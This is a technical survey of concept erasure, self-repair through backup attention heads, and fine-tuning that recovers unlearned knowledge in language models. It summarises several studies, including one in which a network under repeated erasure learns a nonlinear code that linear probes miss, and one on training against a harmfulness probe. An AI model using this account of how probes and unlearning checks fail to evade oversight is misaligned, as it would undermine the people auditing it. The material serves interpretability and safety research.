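Fel and colleagues also describe a mechanism that puts a concept into this form. Many networks contain ReLU units, which add up their inputs and output zero if the total is negative. Suppose a unit receives a + b, where b is the unwanted concept, equal to 1 or −1, and a is an independent feature, equal to 3 or −3. If a is 3, the unit outputs 3 + b, so b passes through. If a is −3, the total is negative for either value of b, so the unit outputs 0.

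On average, half of b gets through, and a linear eraser removes this average by subtracting b/2. This leaves +b/2 in the output when a is positive and −b/2 when a is negative. A linear probe can't recover b from this remainder, because it averages zero for either value of b. A nonlinear probe that also has access to a can undo the change of sign and recover b.

For general a and b, we can isolate the part of the output that changes sign with b:

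½[ReLU(a + b) − ReLU(a − b)] = ½[b + ab / max(|a|, |b|)].

The first term is the linear copy of b, and the second is the product code. If a and b are independent and symmetric about zero, the second term is uncorrelated with both. A layer with many units of different weights averages these terms into a smoother product of the same kind.

The identity holds for any weights, so the code does not depend on training or on erasure. Fel and colleagues checked this in an untrained network. After they projected out the direction that covaried with the concept, a linear probe recovered nothing, but a small neural network's predictions still explained 94 to 95% of the concept's variance (R²). A ReLU layer can therefore encode a concept redundantly even before training, once in its linear part and once in the product code together with a.

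### A network that learned to use the code

Fel and colleagues built a small model to test whether training can make a network rely on the product code. The model had one unwanted feature and six legitimate ones, all independent, normally distributed and useful for predicting a yes-or-no label. The network had one ReLU block below the point of erasure and one above it. They trained it normally, then projected out the direction along which its representation covaried with the unwanted feature. They kept training with this erasure in place, updating the direction at regular intervals.

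The result depended on how often the erasure was updated. In runs with a single random seed, the network could reach an accuracy of at most 0.806 with the unwanted feature and 0.652 without it. With 20 or more steps between updates, the network had time to build a new linear copy of the feature, which a linear probe recovered with an R² of 0.90 to 0.93. Erasing that copy reduced accuracy to about 0.50, lower than if the network had ignored the feature, because the copy had formed along the direction the network used for legitimate features and the erasure damaged those too.

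Updating the direction every 10 steps or more often kept the linear probe's R² at or below 0.014, so the erasure appeared to work. But accuracy remained at 0.80 even immediately after a fresh erasure, and a small neural network recovered the feature with an R² of 0.99. Each update deleted any linear copy that had started to grow but didn't remove the product code, so the code kept growing, from about 4% of the representation's size to 29%, while the block above gradually learned to use it.

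Further training added little to the R² of 0.99, which was already 0.98 just after the first erasure. It mainly changed the size of the code and the network's ability to use it. Repeating the experiment with five seeds and an update every 20 steps gave an R² of 0.95 to 0.96, and the networks came within 0.004 of the best possible accuracy. Updating every 20 steps was frequent enough for the product code to take over after about 600 steps in these runs, but not in the single-seed runs, so the exact threshold means little.

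A control experiment by Fel and colleagues shows the difference between encoding a concept and using it. They removed the upper block, leaving only a linear output layer above the erasure, and updated the direction every 10 steps. A neural network probe still recovered the unwanted feature with an R² of 0.93, but the model's own accuracy fell to 0.50.

Recovery after further training is also poor evidence that a second copy of the feature existed at the time of erasure. When Fel and colleagues did not update the erased direction during training, the network built a new linear copy within 100 steps, and a linear probe then recovered the feature perfectly.

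Larger models don't always develop a nonlinear encoding under this kind of pressure. Fel and colleagues also trained language models to avoid harmful answers, using penalties from a harmfulness probe. Even in the runs that refitted the probe after every update, a nonlinear probe improved on a new linear one by only 0.02 to 0.04 AUROC, about as much as in a model trained without the penalty. These were single-seed runs too.

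### Erasing more than the means

A natural extension of LEACE is to give the eraser squares and products as well. In the example of unequal variances, we could replace x with the pair (x, x²) and linearly erase the concept from the pair. Kernelized erasure does this with much longer lists of features, using a kernel, which is a function that computes similarities between such lists without writing them out.

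The protection covers only the listed features. Suppose x is 1 or −1 with equal probability in one class. In the other, x is 0 with probability 3/4, and 2 or −2 with probability 1/8 each. Both classes have mean 0 and variance 1, so an eraser that works on (x, x²) changes nothing. But the classes share no values, so a probe that checks whether |x| equals 1 always identifies the class. A kernel with fourth powers would reveal the difference, since x⁴ averages 1 in the first class and 4 in the second. Fel and colleagues cite a 2022 paper by Ravfogel and others for the general finding that erasure against one kernel does not protect against other kernels or nonlinear probes.

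Also, an edited list such as (0, −1) does not correspond to any x, because no real number has a square of −1. This is a practical problem when the edited representation has to go back into the network, because the eraser must then return a vector of the original kind.

Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, avoid both problems by projecting the original representation until the distributions of the classes match. Their method, LEOPARD, learns which r dimensions to keep. It measures the mismatch between two classes by

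MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(z, z′)] − 2E[k(x, z)],

where x and x′ are projected points from one class, z and z′ are projected points from the other, and k(u, v) = exp(−‖u − v‖²/2σ²) is close to 1 for nearby points. If the two distributions are the same, points are as similar across classes as within them, and the expression is zero. With this kernel, it is zero only then. In practice LEOPARD averages over a limited sample and makes the mismatch small without reaching zero. Saillenfest and Lemberger found that it left strong linear signals behind, so their better version starts with a LEACE-style projection.

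They tested the result with newly trained neural network probes. The table shows their results for gender in BERT's vectors for biographies. FaRM and KRaM are earlier nonlinear erasers that train a neural network to edit the vectors.

| Representation | Gender probe accuracy | Profession classifier accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.4% | 80.0% |
| FaRM | 58.8% | 55.6% |
| KRaM | 56.4% | 51.4% |
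| LEOPARD after LEACE, 150 dimensions kept | 55.9% | 65.5% |
| LEOPARD after LEACE, 50 dimensions kept | 54.1% | 54.1% |
| Random baseline | 53.5% | 33.5% |

In Naowarat and colleagues' test, erasing gender linearly lowered a profession probe's accuracy by little more than one point. Here, bringing a nonlinear gender probe close to chance lowered profession accuracy by 14 to 29 points. The loss depends on the concept and the representation. On tweets labeled by dialect, FaRM and KRaM brought a dialect probe from 88.0% down to 53.7%, where chance is 50%, and lowered sentiment accuracy by only 1.9 points. LEOPARD, when it kept 15 dimensions, left the dialect probe at 57.2% and lowered sentiment accuracy by 5.6 points. Saillenfest and Lemberger attribute LEOPARD's worse results to the limits of linear projections when a network encodes a concept nonlinearly.

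### Following a nonlinear probe

Avitan and colleagues' own method, MANCE, edits each representation separately, in rounds. It assumes that the representations a network computes for ordinary inputs lie near a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than the whole space, and it is designed to keep the edited representations on that surface.

1. Use a neural network probe to find the direction in which a small change to the representation would most change the prediction of the concept. Every eight rounds, train a new probe.
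2. Find the nearest unedited representations and the main directions in which they vary. Keep only the part of the probe's direction that lies within these.
3. Remove the representation's component along the resulting direction, but limit the move to a fraction of the average distance to those neighbors.

The strongest version, MANCE++, runs LEACE and CovMatch first. Avitan and colleagues tested it on the 39 text combinations and 80 image settings, 119 in all. The image settings paired each of the 40 facial attributes with two sets of other attributes to preserve. They also measured how much each eraser reduced accuracy on a control concept, such as profession when the target was gender. The next table gives the text results for edits that reduced control accuracy by at most three percentage points.

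| Eraser | New probe's margin over the majority guess, in points | At chance, out of settings within the limit |
|---|---|---|
| LEACE | 18.6 | 5 of 39 |
| INLP | 13.8 | 7 of 39 |
| LEACE and CovMatch | 8.9 | 16 of 38 |
| Obliviator | 4.0 | 13 of 39 |
| MANCE++ without the surface constraint | 9.8 | 11 of 30 |
| MANCE | 2.0 | 20 of 39 |
| MANCE++ | 0.0 | 32 of 37 |

The version without the surface constraint used the same preliminary steps and a similar step size, so the constraint seems to account for much of the gain. MANCE++ met a one-point limit in only 33 of the 39 text settings and left an average of 1.6 points. MANCE is also slow, taking about eight minutes to erase gender on a current data-center GPU, compared with a few seconds for LEACE.

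The strongest competitor, Obliviator, uses kernels to measure every kind of statistical dependence between the representation and the concept, and gradually reduces this dependence by reshaping the representation over many rounds. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* reports that erasure preserves more of the useful information when the representations come from more capable models, which separate concepts better. Avitan and colleagues point out that Obliviator's output may have a different number of dimensions from the original, so a researcher can't always put it back into the network. Their comparison with Obliviator is hard to interpret because one table gives it an average of 4.0 points over all 39 settings at the three-point limit, while another shows only 13 settings within the same limit and an average of 0.0.

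Their procedure also favors methods with many steps over LEACE, which has only one. For an iterative eraser, they evaluated every step on the test examples and reported the one that came closest to chance within the limit.

All these scores depend on the choice of probe. Avitan and colleagues tested every eraser with a two-layer neural network, and MANCE itself uses neural network probes to decide what to remove. They state that their scores come from one fixed test and don't guarantee that the concept is unrecoverable. Testing with other families of probe, as *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* did with three, gives stronger evidence of erasure but still covers only those families.

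### The least that perfect erasure can cost

In the example of unequal variances, replacing x with its sign erases the concept perfectly, so no probe of any kind can do better than guessing. Both classes are positive half the time, so the sign carries no information about the concept, but the replacement also discards everything else about x. An eraser can't simply shrink the wide class instead, because it is given x but not the class.

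*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) gives a general limit on what an eraser can preserve. Let X be the original representation, Z the concept and X′ the edited representation. The eraser sees only X, so once we know X, the concept tells us nothing more about X′. This gives

I(X′; X) = I(X′; X, Z) = I(X′; Z) + I(X′; X | Z).

Perfect erasure means that I(X′; Z) = 0. It follows that I(X′; X) ≤ I(X′; X | Z) ≤ H(X | Z), where H(X | Z) is the number of bits still needed to specify X when the concept Z is known.

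The paper assumes a finite number of representations, each occurring with only one value of the concept. The limit then equals H(X) − H(Z), so perfect erasure removes at least as many bits as the concept contains. Suppose there are 1,024 equally common word vectors, half of them male and half female. Specifying a vector takes 10 bits, and gender accounts for one of them. An eraser can pair each male vector with a female one and send both to the same point. Nobody can then recover the gender, and the remaining 9 bits equal the limit.

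If the vectors are not equally common, exact pairs may not exist, and the eraser has to match the two groups with some randomness. Finding the least random match is computationally hard in general, but the paper uses a fast approximation that comes within 0.53 bits of the minimum. The paper also considers imperfect erasers, which must leave at least u − H(X | Z) bits about the concept if they keep u bits about the original. In the word example, an eraser that keeps 9.5 bits leaves at least half a bit about gender.

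The one-bit limit applies to how much information is lost, not how useful that information is. Pairing vectors at random would preserve 9 bits but put unrelated words at the same point. Erasure can also greatly reduce accuracy on a related concept. Suppose there are only two professions, both equally common, and women make up 90% of nurses and 10% of surgeons. After perfect erasure of gender, any classifier has to label the same proportion of men and women as nurses. If that proportion is q, the classifier is wrong on at least |0.9 − q| of the women and |0.1 − q| of the men. These error rates add up to at least 0.8, and men and women are equally common, so accuracy can't exceed 60%, even with the best possible eraser.

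An eraser can be checked without relying on a gender probe. Saillenfest and Lemberger trained profession classifiers on LEOPARD's output and measured, for each profession, the difference between the proportions of men and women that the classifier assigned to it. Perfect erasure would make these differences zero. Their sum over all professions was 0.57 for the original vectors and 0.29 when LEOPARD kept 50 dimensions. With a sum of 0.29, someone who saw only the predicted professions of equal numbers of men and women could guess their gender correctly about 57% of the time. The direct gender probe on the same 50 dimensions was only 0.6 points better than always guessing the more common gender, so it probably missed some of the remaining information.

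The same reasoning casts doubt on the best results for MANCE++. MANCE++ brought the gender probe to chance in 12 of 13 language models, with profession accuracy allowed to fall by at most five points. Avitan and colleagues describe profession as strongly correlated with gender in this data. If a classifier can still recognize professions almost as well as before, then guessing the more common gender in each predicted profession should beat chance, even though their gender probe did not.

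## Copies in other layers and backup components

Erasing a concept at one layer doesn't control what the next layer computes. Researchers have often found that an erased concept is readable again a few layers later, or that deleting an important component barely changes the network's answers. A second copy elsewhere in the network could explain both results. But later layers may also have recomputed the concept, and some of the apparent recovery is a side effect of the deletion.

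### How a concept can return

Most of these experiments use transformers, which keep one vector for each token (a word or piece of a word). Each layer adds to that vector:

x_next = x + attention output + MLP output.

The attention output comes from several attention heads, each of which copies information from other tokens' vectors. The MLP works on one token at a time. Researchers call the running sum the residual stream.

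Suppose someone erases grammatical number from the vector at "walk" in "The kids walk the dog". The plural is still encoded at "kids", so an attention head in the next layer can read it there and write it back at "walk". A probe could have found the copy at "kids" before the erasure, but the new copy at "walk" is computed afterward. Erasing number at "kids" as well would have prevented the new copy.

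If the eraser edits every token's vector, later layers can read only edited vectors, even through attention. Any information they recover about the concept must therefore still be in those vectors in some form. It may be encoded nonlinearly, or something else in the vectors, such as the word's identity, may imply it.

### Erasing part of speech from BERT

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) used INLP to test which grammatical information BERT relies on. They erased a property from BERT's vectors, ran the rest of the network, and measured how often BERT still predicted the right word.

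At the last layer, erasing information about 12 part-of-speech categories took 264 directions and lowered word accuracy from 94.12% to 61.92%. Removing 264 random directions lowered it only to 89.65%. A probe could identify the starts of phrases with 85.12% accuracy, compared with 59.25% for always guessing the more common answer, but erasing that information left word accuracy at 94.21%, slightly higher than before. A probe can therefore find information that the rest of the network doesn't need to predict words.

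They then erased part of speech at one layer and trained new linear probes on the later ones. When the word in question was left unmasked in BERT's input, erasure at any of the first seven layers lowered the later probes' scores by only 5.72 to 12.69 points. Erasure in the second half of the network lowered them by 16.57 to 46.39 points.

When the word was masked, the pattern reversed, and BERT recovered less of the erased information after early erasures than after late ones. After erasure at the second layer, probes at later layers reached only 32.7% to 42.1% accuracy, compared with 31.76% for always guessing the most common category.

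BERT may recover the part of speech by inferring it again from the word's identity, which it has from the start for a visible word but must first guess for a masked one. This doesn't explain why recovery is worse in the second half of the network for visible words, and Elazar and colleagues leave the question open. Alternatively, INLP may have left a nonlinear trace that later layers made linear again, as happened in DINOv2. The edit also skipped the special tokens that mark the start and end of the input, so attention could still draw on any part-of-speech information they held.

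The effect on word prediction is also consistent with recomputation. When Belrose and colleagues repeated the experiment with the smaller edit in *LEACE*, erasing part of speech before layer 8 did little harm to prediction. An early erasure leaves more layers to recompute it, but the same result would appear if BERT used part of speech only in layers near the end.

Erasure with INLP does the most damage at different layers in the two experiments. In Belrose and colleagues' experiment, the damage peaks at layer 6, which may partly reflect the size of the edit, because their random control removed only 18 directions, far fewer than INLP removed. Elazar and colleagues compared each erasure with the removal of equally many random directions, and with visible words they found that the damage peaks at layer 11, as it does with LEACE.

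### Inferring a concept from its correlates

A concept can also be predictable from other information that isn't a copy of it in any useful sense. *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* (Guerner, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with grammatical number, in which a model produces only two verbs, "goes" 70% of the time and "walk" 30% of the time. The model's representation has two coordinates, one for the verb's dictionary form (go or walk) and one for its number.

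In this model, setting the number coordinate to zero removes no information about number. "Go" is always singular and "walk" is always plural, so all 0.88 bits of information about number can still be recovered from the dictionary form. The only projection that removes those bits also removes the dictionary form, which leaves nothing in the representation.

Guerner and colleagues solve this by changing the measurement. They pair each value of one coordinate with independently drawn values of the other, including pairs the model would never produce, and look at the next word the model predicts. If "walk" combined with singular gives "walks", then the number coordinate alone determines the number of the output. The dictionary form carries no information about number in this artificial distribution, so the erasure counts as successful. They report that, by this measure, LEACE finds a single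 direction that contains a large share of two language models' information about verb number.

This distinguishes a correlation that a probe can exploit from an encoding that the model's output stage treats as grammatical number. It gives less assurance about an edit in the middle of a network, because later layers may have learned to infer number from the verb.

### Erasing at every layer

If a concept can return after each erasure, one response is to erase it at every layer, which Belrose and colleagues call concept scrubbing. They fit LEACE at the first layer, apply it, pass the edited vectors to the next layer, and fit a new eraser there. Fitting all the erasers on the unedited network and then applying them together may fail, because each edit changes the vectors that later layers receive. Repeating INLP at every layer is impractical because it removes so many directions that the output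 becomes gibberish.

In the LLaMA and Pythia language models, Belrose and colleagues placed the eraser right after the normalization step at the start of each layer. In the usual transformer design, the residual stream bypasses this point, so it can carry an unedited copy of the concept to later layers. Each layer therefore needs its own eraser, even if no layer recomputes the concept.

They fitted the erasers on about four million tokens with part-of-speech labels from an automatic tagger and tested them on another four million. The table gives the loss in bits per byte, the average number of bits needed to encode each byte of text using the model's predictions, so lower is better. The random control removes the same number of directions at each layer, but chooses them at random. The last column gives the loss of a predictor that uses only token frequencies.

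| Model | Unedited | Random control | Part of speech erased at every layer | Token frequencies only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 13B | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.84 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.90 | 0.99 | 2.79 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.64 | 0.66 | 3.57 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 2.66 |

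Belrose and colleagues conclude that these models rely heavily on linearly encoded part of speech. The increases are large, but three of the Pythia models ended up worse than the frequency table. Losing part of speech alone shouldn't make a model worse than a table that never had that information, so some of the damage must come from feeding the layers vectors unlike any they saw in training. The random control doesn't rule this out. It matches the number of directions removed but not the size of the change, because a few random directions among hundreds or thousands usually contain very little of the variation in the vectors.

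The measured effect also depends on the eraser. Erasing part of speech with SAL, an older method, raised LLaMA 7B's loss to 3.24, compared with 1.73 for LEACE. Belrose and colleagues attribute the difference to collateral damage and say that using SAL alone would have led them to overestimate the effect of part of speech. LEACE could also overestimate it, to a lesser degree.

Scrubbing blocks linear copies at every layer, but it doesn't show which copies already existed and which the network had just recomputed. Belrose and colleagues wondered whether a network trained under such constraints could encode the concept nonlinearly instead. Fel and colleagues' small network learned to use the product code, which shows that this can happen.

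### Backup heads

Attention heads provide the best-known evidence that one component can take over from another. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, fills in a missing name. In one example, the sentence mentions Mary and John going to a store and breaks off just as John gives someone a drink, so the next word should be "Mary". The model preferred the right name to the wrong one in 99.3% of such sentences.

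They found three heads, which they called name movers, that attend to "Mary" and copy the name to the end of the sentence. To knock out a head, they replaced its output with its average over similar sentences containing other names, which removes the particular name but keeps what the sentences have in common. They measured the effect on the logit difference, which is how much higher the model scores "Mary" than "John" before it converts the scores to probabilities.

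Knocking out all three name movers reduced the logit difference by only 5%. Other heads copied the name instead, and Wang and colleagues called the eight most influential ones backup name movers. Before the knockout, these eight heads behaved differently from one another. Four closely resembled name movers, two attended equally to both names, one favored the first "John", and one seemed to track the subjects of clauses.

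Wang and colleagues point out that training is unlikely to produce perfectly redundant parts. Heads are more likely to look redundant on a narrow task that is a small part of what the model was trained to do. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, later observed the backup heads moving names in ordinary text even when nothing was knocked out.

Backups are hard to find by testing one head at a time. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) ranked the 141 heads of GPT-2 small other than the name movers by the effect of removing each one alone. This ranking identified the eight backups with an AUROC of only 0.60. Ranking the heads by how much their importance grew after the name movers were removed raised the AUROC to 0.94. Someone who removes every component that seems important in the undamaged network can therefore miss most of the backups.

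Wang and colleagues suspected that the backups were caused by dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training so that it learns not to depend on any one part. But *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) reports similar compensation in a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family that was trained without dropout. Dropout is therefore not necessary for compensation, although it may have contributed in GPT-2 small.

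### Compensation without a second copy

McGrath and colleagues tested the Chinchilla model on 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played. They replaced the output of one attention layer with its output on other prompts and measured the score of the model's original top answer. When they did this at layer 18, for example, attention at layer 20 contributed more to the answer than before. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads when it lost one. When the replaced layer was in the middle of the model, changes in later layers restored about 70% of the lost score.

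Other attention layers taking over accounted for only part of that 70%. Late MLPs, which often lower the top answer's score in the undamaged model, also lowered it less after the deletion. Rushing and Nanda explain why this looks like repair. Suppose one component adds 1 to an answer's score, and a later one responds by subtracting 0.7, for a net effect of 0.3. Deleting the first component also removes the subtraction, so the score falls by only 0.3. By the usual measure, the network has repaired 0.7 of the damage, even though nothing has replaced the missing component.

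Each mechanism's share of the compensation changed with depth. In early layers of the Chinchilla model, most of the compensation came from other attention layers. At layer 23 of 32, where it was most predictable, almost all of it came from MLPs subtracting less.

Rushing and Nanda measured compensation for single heads in several families of models. A head's direct effect is what its own output adds to the score of the correct next token. They define self-repair as

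self-repair = change in the score − change in the head's direct effect.

If a head adds 0.5 to the score but removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. In Pythia-1B, tested on a million tokens of its training data, many heads showed some self-repair on average, but it was incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. Removing a helpful head sometimes raised the score.

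Part of this repair comes from normalization. Before a transformer computes its scores, it divides the final vector by a number S proportional to the vector's length. Removing a head that agrees with the rest of the network shortens the vector, so S falls to a smaller value S′ and everything that remains gets scaled up. If nothing else responds, the score changes by

(S/S′ − 1) × original score + (S/S′) × change in direct effect.

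Suppose the original score is 10, the head contributed 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. The score changes by 0.02 × 10 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.31. Normalization made up for 0.19 of the 0.5 lost, or 38%, even though no other component changed its output.

Rushing and Nanda found that setting a helpful last-layer head's output to zero in Pythia-160M could raise the score, even though only normalization comes after the head.

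Across models, they estimate that normalization restores about 30% of a head's direct effect on the tokens where that effect is largest. Elsewhere they describe the 30% as a share of the self-repair, which is a different quantity. If self-repair restored 60% of a head's effect, 30% of the effect would be half of the repair. They treat the number as a rough indication because the ratios vary so much, and they limited each ratio to between 0 and 100% before averaging.

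The MLP contribution often comes from a few neurons that suppress the answer in the undamaged model and suppress it less after the deletion. In Llama-7B, a single neuron out of 11,008 in the last MLP often made up for 10% or more of a deleted head's effect. The neurons involved vary with the prompt. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten largest contributors on more than 16% of the tokens studied.

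*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that such opposition is common in undamaged networks. The paper compared what successive layers add to the residual stream over about 100,000 tokens. In five of the seven model families studied, a layer's output tended to point partly against the previous layer's output, with an average cosine of about −0.2. The pattern develops during training. In OLMo 7B it was absent after 5% of training and had begun to appear by 21%.

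To test whether a layer responds to its predecessor, Patrawala and colleagues scaled the predecessor's output up or down. Doubling that output made the next layer oppose it more strongly. Removing it often reversed the next layer's response, so that it pointed in the direction of the missing output. This looks like active replacement, but they caution that removing a layer's whole output puts the model in a state it never normally reaches, and that the reversal may have a separate cause.

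They also estimated how a layer responds to small changes along particular directions. For many of the main directions in the preceding layer's output, the response was close to −1, which means the layer cancels what the preceding layer adds there. Deleting a concept from such a direction would change little downstream, even if the network held no other copy, because the next layer would have cancelled it anyway.

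GPT-2 was one of the two families without this pattern, so the pattern can't explain GPT-2's backup name movers. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) offers a related explanation for them, arguing that the opposition between components is a permanent feature of the undamaged model and that ablation only exposes it. On the name task, seven of the reachable heads follow the paper's proposed rule for how the response depends on the size of the ablation, and the paper classifies all seven as counterweights.

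### One source with several readers

Even when another head does take over, the network may have stored the information only once. The name movers and their backups all depend on the same fact, that the missing name is "Mary", and that name is in the sentence. Knocking out the name movers doesn't change the vector at "Mary", so a backup head can still read it.

Rushing and Nanda fed the residual stream that the name movers read directly to the backup heads. The backup heads began to move names, which suggests that both groups respond to the same signal and that something between the two groups normally removes it.

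Rushing and Nanda offer a broader hypothesis, which they call iterative inference. Under this hypothesis, the current vector is a guess at the answer that each layer may improve, so later heads can complete a task that an earlier head did not. But the heads that attend to the previous token and those that continue repeated sequences don't seem to have backups, which they present as evidence against the hypothesis as a general account.

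Compensation shows that several parts can perform the same function, but those parts may all depend on one stored copy. Parts that affect the same behavior may also do different things. In 2025, for example, researchers reported that several directions with separable effects control refusal in language models.

Three measurements, taken in order, would separate these possibilities for a deleted head.

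1. Delete the head, but hold the outputs of all later components and the normalization factor at their values from the undamaged run. Any part of the answer that remains was already there.
2. Release the normalization factor, then the later components. This shows how much of the recovery comes from rescaling, from components that add more to the answer, and from components that oppose it less.
3. For the components that add more, delete the information that the original head was reading. If the backup now fails too, both heads depended on the same stored copy. If it still works, it has another source.

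For the name task, the third step means erasing the name at "Mary" before either group of heads reads it. That may not be enough, because GPT-2 small also copies information about a name to the token that follows it. A fair test would have to erase the name at every token where a probe can detect it.

McGrath and colleagues measured effects on the model's output scores, so their results don't establish whether networks also restore missing internal features or whether a new probe could recover an erased concept.

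Elazar and colleagues' BERT experiment would need different controls. A nonlinear probe applied right after the erasure would show whether part of speech was still present at that layer. Another control would prevent later attention heads from drawing selectively on other tokens. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026), which studies how language models recover from corrupted inputs, does this by making selected heads attend equally to the current token and all earlier ones. Because BERT reads in both directions, its selected heads would have to attend equally to every token in the sentence.

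Words that can be more than one part of speech would provide a further test. "Run" can be a noun or a verb, so its identity alone doesn't reveal which it is in a given sentence. If BERT recovers the part of speech for unambiguous words but not for words like "run", it is probably inferring the part of speech from the word's identity. If BERT also recovers it for words like "run", but only while attention can still select other tokens, it is using the context.

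## Fine-tuning that brings unlearned knowledge back

A probe on one layer can't detect everything a model's weights store, so researchers usually test unlearning through relearning, as in the example of the forty facts about a novelist. Many of these experiments have recovered knowledge that seemed to be gone.

### What unlearning methods optimize

A language model learns a text by making it more probable. Training lowers the loss −log p, where p is the probability the model gives the text. Gradient ascent does the reverse and raises the loss on the forget set. The loss has no upper limit, so too much gradient ascent can wreck the model. Gradient difference guards against this by also training on the retain set. It minimizes

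−L_forget + αL_retain,

where L_forget and L_retain are the losses on the two sets and α controls how much the retain set counts.

Negative preference optimization (NPO) also makes the forget set less probable, but it compares p with p₀, the probability that the original model gave the text. Its usual loss is

(2/β) log(1 + (p/p₀)^β),

where β is a positive constant. At the start p equals p₀, and NPO pushes log p down as strongly as gradient ascent does. The push then weakens as p falls. With β = 1, it has a fifth of its original strength once p has dropped to a ninth of p₀. This makes NPO less likely to wreck the model.

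Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) acts on the representations at a chosen layer. It minimizes

‖h(x) − cu‖² + α‖h(x′) − h₀(x′)‖²,

where x is a forget-set text, x′ is a retain-set text, h and h₀ are the representations in the current and original models, u is a fixed random direction and c is a constant. The first term pushes the representation of forget-set text toward a meaningless vector. The second keeps other representations where they were.

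These objectives depend only on the model's outputs or on one layer's activations, so a model can satisfy them while its weights still contain the knowledge. Hu, Fu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* that gradient ascent and NPO lower the probability of each token given the tokens before it, but do not remove the associations between different parts of a text. A model that relearns the beginning of a memorized passage may therefore be able to continue it.

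### Training on some facts and testing on others

The simplest relearning test fine-tunes the model on the forget set and measures how fast the knowledge returns. In *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026), models unlearned with gradient ascent or NPO recovered the knowledge quickly. But the forget set contains the answers, so the model may simply be learning them again.

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed a test that avoids this. They start from a strict definition of removal. Suppose the question is whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. If the true answer had been different, the weights after unlearning should have come out the same, apart from randomness in training. With Y for the answer, θ for the original weights and U(θ) for the unlearned weights, this means

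I(U(θ); Y) = 0.

Researchers can test for remaining information by splitting a set of facts that can't be guessed from one another into two parts, T and V. They make the model unlearn both parts, retrain it on T alone, and ask it about V. Training on T can undo a general tendency to withhold this kind of fact, but it can't teach the facts in V.

Deeb and Roger used four datasets. The first asked for the years of 20th-century events. The second came from a general exam benchmark, with its subjects grouped into separate categories. The third came from a benchmark of hazardous knowledge, after they filtered out overlapping questions. The fourth covered invented people with random birth years, which they first taught the model by fine-tuning. Each dataset had five parts of 157 questions. Four parts (628 questions) served as T and the fifth as V, and they repeated the test with a different part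 as V.

The experiments tested gradient difference, RMU and training on random incorrect answers, mostly on the language model Llama 3 8B. The strength of each method was set so that accuracy on the retain set fell by at most 5% of its original value. Unlearning used plain sentences, while retraining and testing used multiple-choice questions, so the test measured knowledge of the facts rather than of a particular wording.

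They scored the result by

recovery rate = (unlearned model's accuracy on V after retraining on T) / (original model's accuracy on V after retraining on T).

For the three datasets of facts learned in pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% with every method. Even when RMU was so strong that retain accuracy fell to 25%, retraining restored most of the accuracy on the dates of events.

The recovery rate includes points earned by guessing. Suppose the original model scores 80% on four-option questions. A model that had lost all the tested knowledge would still score about 25% by guessing, which is a recovery rate of 31%. A recovery rate of 88% would correspond to a score of about 70%, well above guessing.

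The test also depends on T revealing nothing about V. To check this for the birthdays, Deeb and Roger retrained a model that had never been trained on any of them, and its best score on V was 31.2%. The same check can't be done for pretrained facts, because it would need a version of Llama 3 that had never been trained on them. For those datasets, the test relies on choosing questions with little in common.

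For the invented birthdays, the recovery rate stayed high for RMU but was below 35% for gradient difference and for training on incorrect answers, which is about what guessing would give. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes relatively superficial changes that are easy to reverse. If so, benchmarks that teach a model invented facts and then remove them will make unlearning look more effective than it is on pretrained knowledge. They had only one such dataset, though, and the results depended on how it was built. In an earlier version, some names appeared more than once with different birthdays, and retraining did recover the information.

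### Related text and similar sentences

Hu and colleagues tested whether text less closely related to the forgotten material could also bring it back. They used TOFU, a benchmark of questions and answers about fictitious authors. After unlearning, they trained the model on questions that mentioned one of an author's books and then asked about another. The model again named *Le Petit Sultan*, which had not appeared in the new training data. When unlearning had been brief, the model recovered the missing titles more than 70% of the time. Recovery was less successful after longer unlearning, or when training ran for more than 40 steps.

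Training on general information about a topic could also restore exact wording. Hu and colleagues made a model memorize an excerpt from a Harry Potter novel, made it unlearn the excerpt, and then trained it on generic facts about the characters. They gave the model the first halves of 15 passages and scored how closely its continuations matched the original word sequences, from 0 to 1. The model scored 0.84 before unlearning. Unlearning with gradient ascent lowered the score to 0.19, and training on the generic facts raised it to 0.78. With NPO, the score fell to 0.03 and then rose to 0.72.

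Their results for RMU depended on the question format. RMU models easily regained the ability to answer multiple-choice questions, but not to complete sentences.

Hu and colleagues studied the mechanism in a smaller experiment. They made a model memorize lists of first names in which the pair "Anthony Mark" appeared between one and seven times, then applied unlearning until it no longer produced the pair. Next they trained it on the same lists, cut off after "Anthony", and measured how often it continued with "Mark".

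| Training steps | Pair had appeared once | 3 times | 5 times | 7 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0% | 1% | 2% | 8% |
| 12 | 0% | 1% | 17% | 48% |
| 17 | 0% | 23% | 97% | 100% |

The association between "Anthony" and "Mark" had survived, and making "Anthony" more probable was enough to bring back "Mark". The new training text never contained "Mark", and it can't simply have taught the model to produce common names, because the pair never returned when it had appeared only once.

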